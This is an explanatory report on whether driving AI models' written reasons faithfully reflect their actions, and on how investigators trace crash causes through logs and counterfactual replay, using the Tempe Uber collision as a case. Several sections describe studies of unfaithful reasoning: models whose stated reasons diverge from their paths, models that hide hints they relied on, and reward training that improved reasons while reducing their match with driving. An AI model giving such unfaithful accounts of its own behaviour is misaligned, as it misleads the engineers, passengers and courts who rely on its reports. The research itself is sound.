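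NVIDIA used 700,000 video clips to teach the model to write reasons. For some clips, a human labeller marked what might matter in the first two seconds, watched the next six to see what the driver did, and wrote a sentence connecting the two. Language models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the clips in a similar way. The labels therefore reconstruct a driver's reasons from a recording. A VLA that imitates them learns what a good reason looks like, but the labels contain no information about how the VLA chooses its own path.

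Other developers can now train on similar material. In September 2026, Motional (2026) released nuReasoning, a dataset of 20,000 unusual road scenes with 247,000 annotations. In one scene, a car in a construction zone at night correctly stops for a small animal crossing the road, according to the annotation. The stop could be mistaken for a software failure.

### Rewarding agreement

After the imitation stage, NVIDIA trained the model further with rewards. A larger model graded each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference. A simple program converted the path into basic actions, such as "steer left", and gave 1 point if they matched the text in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. A third reward was for safe, smooth paths. The results below are for a small version of the model.

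| Training | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Agreement of text and path (0 to 1) | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for the quality of its reasons, the reasons improved but matched the model's driving less often. A developer who judged the model by its reasons would have thought it had become more trustworthy.

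Learning to write reasons seems to improve a model's driving. Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of 75 difficult simulated scenes, compared with 17% for a version trained without reasons. But Foutter and colleagues distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that is faithful. An annotator compared 200 samples from Alpamayo models before and after the reward stage, and the paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

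NVIDIA launched a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, in June 2026 (Awan, 2026, *Nvidia launches Alpamayo 2 Super for reasoning-based autonomous driving*). NVIDIA tells developers that the written reasons help diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. The results it published with this advice cover path error, reasoning quality and simulated driving, but not whether the written reasons match the path.

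### Editing the reason

To find out whether the text affects the path, Manalu and colleagues recorded a model's own reason and path, edited the reason, and had the model produce a new path from the same images. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, swapped in a decision from another scene, rewrote it with a wrong decision (such as "nudge left" instead of "nudge right"), or negated it with a fixed sentence. A model might react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

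$$\Delta_T=D(a_T,a_{\text{self}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a_{\text{self}})$$

*D* is the average distance between two paths, *a*₍self₎ is the path from the model's own text, and *a*₍T₎ is the path after edit *T*. The table gives this effect in metres. For comparison, the last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Wrong decision | Negated | Cameras blanked |
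|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | -0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to wrong text. For ORION, a wrong decision in the text had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo 1.5, which had more reward training than Alpamayo-R1, did respond to the text's meaning, but even a wrong decision moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting its text changed almost nothing. The images and recent movements seem enough to produce its usual path, but contrary text can move the car off that path.

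In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in a driving simulator. They found that ORION's text influences its driving, but not through its meaning. On an empty road, they replaced ORION's text with text it had written on another occasion while braking. ORION's predicted path got shorter at 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4% and 0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

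Text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened Alpamayo 1.5's path, and text about accelerating lengthened it. The researchers then placed an obstacle in the simulated road and gave the model text describing the road as clear. It hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped for her when it wrote its own text. When the obstacle was a stopped car blocking the lane, the false text had no effect. The simulator's images were unlike those Alpamayo was trained on, which probably made it rely on the text more than it would on a real road.

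When a car's path depends on the model's written reasoning, that reasoning explains the path better, but a mistake in it can cause a crash.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), however, found that giving Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons didn't change its path at all. The test used only one scene, and the images in it may have left little doubt about what to do.

### Why agreement doesn't prove that the text caused the action

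Checking whether the text and the path agree would be much easier than editing thousands of reasons. Manalu and colleagues also ran this check, on scenes where the text stated a move to the left or right. AutoVLA's path went in the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5's in only 71 of 155. AutoVLA's reasons look far more faithful by this measure, but its path depended less on their content than Alpamayo 1.5's did. Nguyen and colleagues found the same reversal with ORION, whose text agreed with its driving better than Alpamayo's did.

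A driving model's text and path can agree because both come from the same images. Suppose the cameras show a pedestrian in each of 100 scenes, and each time the model writes "Stop for the pedestrian" and stops. The text and path agree in every scene. An engineer then replaces the text with "The road is clear", and the car still stops every time. You could have predicted the stops from the original text, but it did not help cause them. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes some driving models in which the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text.

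Foutter and colleagues prove a more general version. If a model computed its path entirely from the text it wrote, a perfect judge would always find that the two agreed. But agreement doesn't show that the path came entirely from the text, because a model can write consistent text and still compute the path without using it.

Editing tests can also mislead, because a small effect doesn't prove that the text never matters. If the images and the text are each enough to make the model brake, deleting the text won't stop it from braking.

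### Removing the object that the text names

Even if the text affects the path, the car may not have stopped because of the pedestrian the text mentions. Manalu and colleagues tested this by using image-editing software to erase the object a model had named, along with its shadow and reflections. They then let the model write a new reason and produce a new path.

In their new reasons, the models never treated the erased object as still there, which is good evidence that they base their reasons on the images. Their paths didn't always change with the reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The truck can't have determined the path, just as the traffic cone was not why Kenny and colleagues' test car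 stopped.

### Hints that models don't mention

A reason can also be true but leave out something that mattered. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) therefore requires written reasoning to be complete, meaning it states every critical cause of the conclusion.

Researchers test general language models for omissions by planting a hint. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that favours one answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. Then they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *SIFT* (2026) explains that nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers need cases where they planted the real cause themselves.

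In an early study of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the example questions so that the correct answer was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions but gave other reasons for their choice. Cues like this could shift answers by up to 36%, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. Two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned the hints they used 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

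More recent work suggests that asking for better reasons doesn't solve the problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The model wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but the measured necessity of the steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that answers tended to be less faithful when the model was more uncertain about them. If VLAs behave the same way, their reasons will be least reliable in unusual scenes, where people most want an explanation.

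A driving model may rely on the car's recent movements without mentioning them in its reasoning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the reasoning from driving models barely changed how well they planned, while removing information about the car's motion and route made their planning much worse. A model might keep slowing the car mainly because it was already slowing, but write that it is slowing for a pedestrian. An engineer could test this by giving the model a false recent speed and checking whether the planned path changes and whether the reasoning mentions speed.

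### Using a mismatch as a warning

An unfaithful reason can still be useful if it contradicts the path. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 and judged 50 unreliable. Most of the unreliable ones described something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Only 16 of 42 reasons for lane changes were reliable.

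Among the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). The sample is small, but the results suggest that a program could compare the text with the path while the car drives and raise an alarm when the two differ.

The program needs lane positions because a car following a bend can appear to be changing lanes. Four language models acting as judges reached F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.82 with lane information, up from 0.56 to 0.62 without it, where 1 is a perfect score. Bends may also explain part of Alpamayo 1.5's poor result in Manalu and colleagues' direction test, which used only the side where the path ended. False alarms were common even with lane information, and the program can't detect an unsafe path that matches the written reasoning.

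### Translating internal activity into text

Some researchers try to read the model's activations, the internal numbers that change with each input, instead of relying on its written reasoning. In December 2025, Anthropic listed work on "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in plain language. Unlike a concept layer, which reports scores for a fixed list of concepts, they can answer questions that nobody planned for.

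Suppose someone built a tool that could describe what the activations in a vision-language-action (VLA) model represent. After an unexplained stop, an engineer could use it on the activations from the moment of braking. If the model's written reason was a wet road but the tool described a man standing at a bus shelter, she would know to check whether the model had mistaken a poster on the shelter for a person.

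But the answer is also text from a language model, so it could be a plausible guess. The engineer would still have to erase the poster from the images and rerun the car's software.

### A reason for a passenger or a court

The car could show a passenger the written reason as soon as it has checked that its path matches the text and that its detectors logged the object the text names. The screen could then show "The car's plan was to stop for a pedestrian", which describes the plan but not its cause. If either check fails, the company should tell the passenger that it doesn't yet know why the car stopped. The company could later rerun the scene without the pedestrian and send the passenger the result.

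A court should be more demanding, because the company may offer the text as proof that its car behaved properly. The log shows what the software wrote and when. If the text correctly mentioned a cyclist before a collision, that is good evidence that information about her had reached the language model, so the investigator can focus on what happened after it did.

The absence of a cyclist from the text does little to show that the car failed to detect one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* gives the example of a car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies her as a static sign, while its written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the text would look for the wrong fault, and a court might wrongly conclude that the cameras had missed her.

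To establish the cause, an expert would have to rerun the model with the text edited and then with the cyclist erased. That requires the original images, the car's recent movements, the route instruction, the exact version of the model and the random numbers it started from. If the company has kept only the text and the path, the expert can check whether they agree, but not whether one caused the other.

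## The Tempe collision: finding the cause from records

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving software was controlling the car, a Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States but does not assign blame. Its investigators based the explanation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) on logs, videos, phone records, interviews and simulations, as the car had produced no written reasons for its actions.

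### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of that kind of object.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and the car's response |
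|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
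| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out from her movement that she was crossing. It predicted that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

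Uber had built in the delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond set limits, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when the second began. If the danger remained afterwards, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could prevent the crash, not merely make it less severe.

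### The operator and the company

Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down at the centre console about six seconds before impact and looking up again about one second before. She had looked down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

The operator told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet connected to the driving software. But the camera had filmed her placing a phone in the console, the tablet's log recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and streaming records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react. It named the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause.

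The investigators also asked why Uber had depended so heavily on her attention. People are very bad at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, and she had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators about five months earlier. It rarely reviewed the videos from inside its cars, although the reviews had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. It had no safety division and no manager responsible only for safety.

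Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced.

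### Which evidence supported which finding

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What the software took her for, and when | Time-stamped logs, played back with the sensor data |
| Why it lost her previous positions and delayed braking | The software's design rules and braking limits, with Uber's reasons for them |
| What the operator was doing | Video from inside the car, the tablet's log and streaming records |
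| Whether an attentive operator could have seen the pedestrian | A night-time test on the same road |
| Whether Uber should have expected people to cross there | Interviews with operators, and the content of their training |
| Whether the Volvo's own brakes would have helped | Simulations and track tests |

The log shows that the tracking history was missing after each change of classification. Uber had designed the software to work this way, but someone who read the log without knowing the design might have mistaken the missing history for a sensor failure.

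The video alone could also have misled a court into concluding that nobody could have avoided the pedestrian. In the recordings from the front of the car, she appears out of the darkness only about two seconds before impact. Four days later, police drove the same car along the road at night while an officer in dark clothes stood with a bicycle where she had crossed. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away.

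By 1.5 seconds before impact, the car had begun to slow for a right turn at the next junction. As in the cone test, the obvious explanation, that the car was reacting late to the pedestrian, was wrong.

### What an explanation of the model could have added

The NTSB treated the changing classifications as a limitation that Uber should have expected in an experimental system. A feature attribution might have helped an engineer trying to improve the classifier, perhaps by showing that the wheels pushed the answer towards "bicycle" while the woman's outline pushed it towards "other". The planted-fault experiments with image classifiers are a reason to test any such finding before acting on it.

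The attribution would not have shown the most important fault in the software, though. The code that discarded her previous positions ran after the classifier had produced its output, so an explanation of the classifier could not include that code or the braking delay, which came later still.

A sentence from the car could have explained more of what the software was doing. At 2.5 seconds before impact, a sentence that matched the software's output would have been "Bicycle moving along the left lane". That would have misdescribed what was happening on the road, but it would have shown an engineer that the software was not predicting that the pedestrian would cross. The operator needed a warning more than a reason, and even "Unknown object ahead" might have made her look up if the car had announced it four seconds before impact.

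Neither explanation would have mentioned the television show, the missing second operator or the disabled Volvo brakes, because none of these was an input to a model. An investigator who asked only why the software had acted as it did could have recommended a better classifier and left Uber with one unsupervised person in each car.

### Changing one thing and running it again

Counterfactual replay is a counterfactual test that starts from a recorded event:

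1. Restore the system to its recorded state at a chosen moment.
2. Change one element, such as a rule, an input or an action.
3. Let the system continue from there.
4. Compare the outcome with a second rerun in which nothing was changed.

The last step matters because a rerun may not reproduce the original event. If the car avoids the pedestrian even when nothing has been changed, the replay has not reproduced what happened in Tempe.

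The logged speeds allow a rough version of this on paper. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43.2 mph. Uber limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. The estimates below assume that the brakes respond instantly and that the pedestrian's position does not change.

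| Change to the software | Estimated speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| Remove the delay | Slightly under 39 mph |
| Remove the delay and allow braking to reduce the severity of a crash | 35 mph |
| Also let braking build up four times as fast, as Uber did after the crash | 23 mph |

Removing only the delay would have changed little. The software would have calculated at once that it couldn't prevent the crash within its limits, so it would have sounded the alarm a second earlier and slowed gently. An investigator who tested only that change might have concluded that the delay was harmless. When several safeguards are missing, restoring one can have almost no effect unless others are restored, so investigators also need to test changes in combination.

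Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that the new software could handle the situation, but it doesn't show which of Uber's changes would have saved her. By then, the software kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer delayed braking.

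Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, which makes the system look better than it would with real ones. But the British test centre Thatcham Research got similar results on a track with a real car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

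### When replay gives the wrong answer

In the simulations where Volvo's car missed the woman, it slowed down enough for her to walk clear, assuming she kept a steady pace. In the real video, she looks towards the car about a second before impact. If she had heard hard braking and stopped, the car might still have hit her. A replay that moves everyone else along their recorded paths can't show such a reaction.

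A change early in the event also makes the recording less useful. Once the simulated car brakes or steers differently from the real one, its cameras and lidar would receive data that isn't in the log. Engineers have to generate the missing data, and the software may respond differently to generated images than to real ones.

Some causes can't be replayed. Engineers can simulate the collision with an alert operator, but they can't rerun Uber's decision to use single operators to see whether a colleague would have told the Tempe operator to put her phone away.

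Random choices in the software can also make a rerun end differently by chance. The remedy is to run both the changed and the unchanged version several times.

### Replaying the failures of AI agents

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how well language models can diagnose failures, using replay to judge the diagnoses. Small AI agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The researchers selected 62 failed runs and asked 13 models to choose one step in each run and replace the agent's action at that step.

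A program restored the shop to its state before that step and verified that every recorded observation came out identical. The same agent then continued five times from the replacement action *a*′ and five times from its own original action *a*:

$$\text{causal repair}=\frac{\text{successes after }a'}{5}-\frac{\text{successes after }a}{5}$$

In one run, an agent failed a task about late-delivery refunds because it sent the customer an incorrect or incomplete email. Seven models corrected the email, and with each correction the agent succeeded in all five reruns. It had succeeded in only one of five with the original email, so each correction raised the success rate by 80 percentage points. Another model instead changed a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed every rerun, compared with three successes in five with its original refund, so this diagnosis scored -60.

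The best model, Grok 4.7, repaired 51.3 points on average (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and the worst repaired 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired even once.

An engineer who doesn't compare a correction with the original action could easily mistake luck for a successful repair. When Canale and Soulis restarted agents at a random step without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The figure might be higher for other failures, because the researchers kept only those from which agents rarely recovered when restarted at an early step.

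They also found that agreement among models is a poor substitute for replay. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as the majority of the other models in 87% of the runs, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing them. A model that explains failures well may also not be good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could study a whole failed run, but 30.6 when it had to supervise the same runs as they unfolded.

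Canale and Soulis point out that people can make a successful repair without identifying the original cause. In Tempe, the Volvo's own brakes would probably have saved the pedestrian, but the software would still have failed to recognise that she was crossing.

### How Zoox and Waymo found and checked their repairs

Robotaxis still make wrong predictions about other road users. In the Las Vegas crash of April 2025, the Zoox robotaxi predicted that a car approaching from the side would drive on, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped (Claims Journal, 2025). Zoox attributed the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*.

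The investigation into Zoox's hard braking shows how a regulator can check a repair. NHTSA obtained data from Zoox on when the software had braked harder than certain thresholds, and used that data to decide which collisions the cars had contributed to. Zoox had updated every affected car by November 2024. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) records that the agency closed the case in March 2025, partly because data from after the update showed that the problem was resolved. The later data is better evidence than a simulation because it comes from real traffic, although Zoox supplied it.

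Waymo's fix for cars that passed stopped school buses has been less conclusive. In the autumn of 2025, its cars would stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then drive on too early. Waymo's engineers noticed that this was happening more often and traced one cause to a software release of August 20, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and they began to classify themselves as blocking the school bus.

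Waymo did not state in the recall report whether the prediction method was learned from data, though such methods usually are. Waymo could make the repair without explaining how the method worked internally. It changed the priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus came before getting out of the way, validated the change, and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17.

In January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes these events, but NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. A replay of the driving software alone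 might show only that the car followed the assistant's answer. To find out why that answer was wrong, investigators need to know what the assistant could see and how Waymo trains its assistants.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported violations had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation.

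Waymo may have repaired the fault it found while other faults continued to produce the same behaviour. Similarly, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* lists several causes for Zoox's cars crossing lane lines near junctions, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles and unexpected changes of route. A company can replay an incident to check that a repair works in that case, but it has to monitor the whole fleet to confirm that the behaviour has stopped.

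### What recorders have to store

The Tempe investigators could reconstruct the changing classifications because Uber had chosen to log them and gave investigators the data. The general US rule on crash recorders, Part 563 of the federal vehicle safety regulations, would not have required this. It doesn't require carmakers to install a recorder, but if they do, the recorder must store certain data, including the car's speed, the use of the accelerator and brakes, and whether the driver wore a seat belt. A December 2024 amendment lengthens the pre-crash record of speed, accelerator and brakes from five seconds to 20, and increases the readings from two a second to ten. It gives carmakers time to comply.

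Even the longer record would show only that the car approached at about 44 mph and did not brake. That record might not exist, because this rule requires a recorder to save crash data only if an airbag or similar device deploys or the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds. The Volvo's airbags did not deploy, and 0.7 seconds after it hit the woman, it was still travelling at 37 mph.

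UN Regulation No. 157, which applies in Europe to cars that can keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention, requires a separate log for the automated system. The log records when the system switched on or off, signalled the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. This would help investigators establish whether the driver or the software was in control, but not why the software acted as it did. To find out why, they need the sensor data, the classifications and predicted paths, the software version and its settings, and any messages to and from remote staff.

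### Explanations for crews and for investigators

Aviation regulators have been more explicit about who needs which explanation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Operational explanations are for the people using a system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. They must be understandable, relevant and timely, with no more detail than the situation allows. Development and post-operational explanations are for engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators, who have time to examine how the system produced its output.

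EASA also expects developers to record the data needed to explain afterwards what the system did and how it interacted with its user. The guidance is not binding, but in November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

By this division, the operator in Tempe should have received a short warning as soon as the software detected something in the road that it could not classify consistently. The investigators needed the full list of classifications, and the video and tablet log that showed what the operator was doing at the time.
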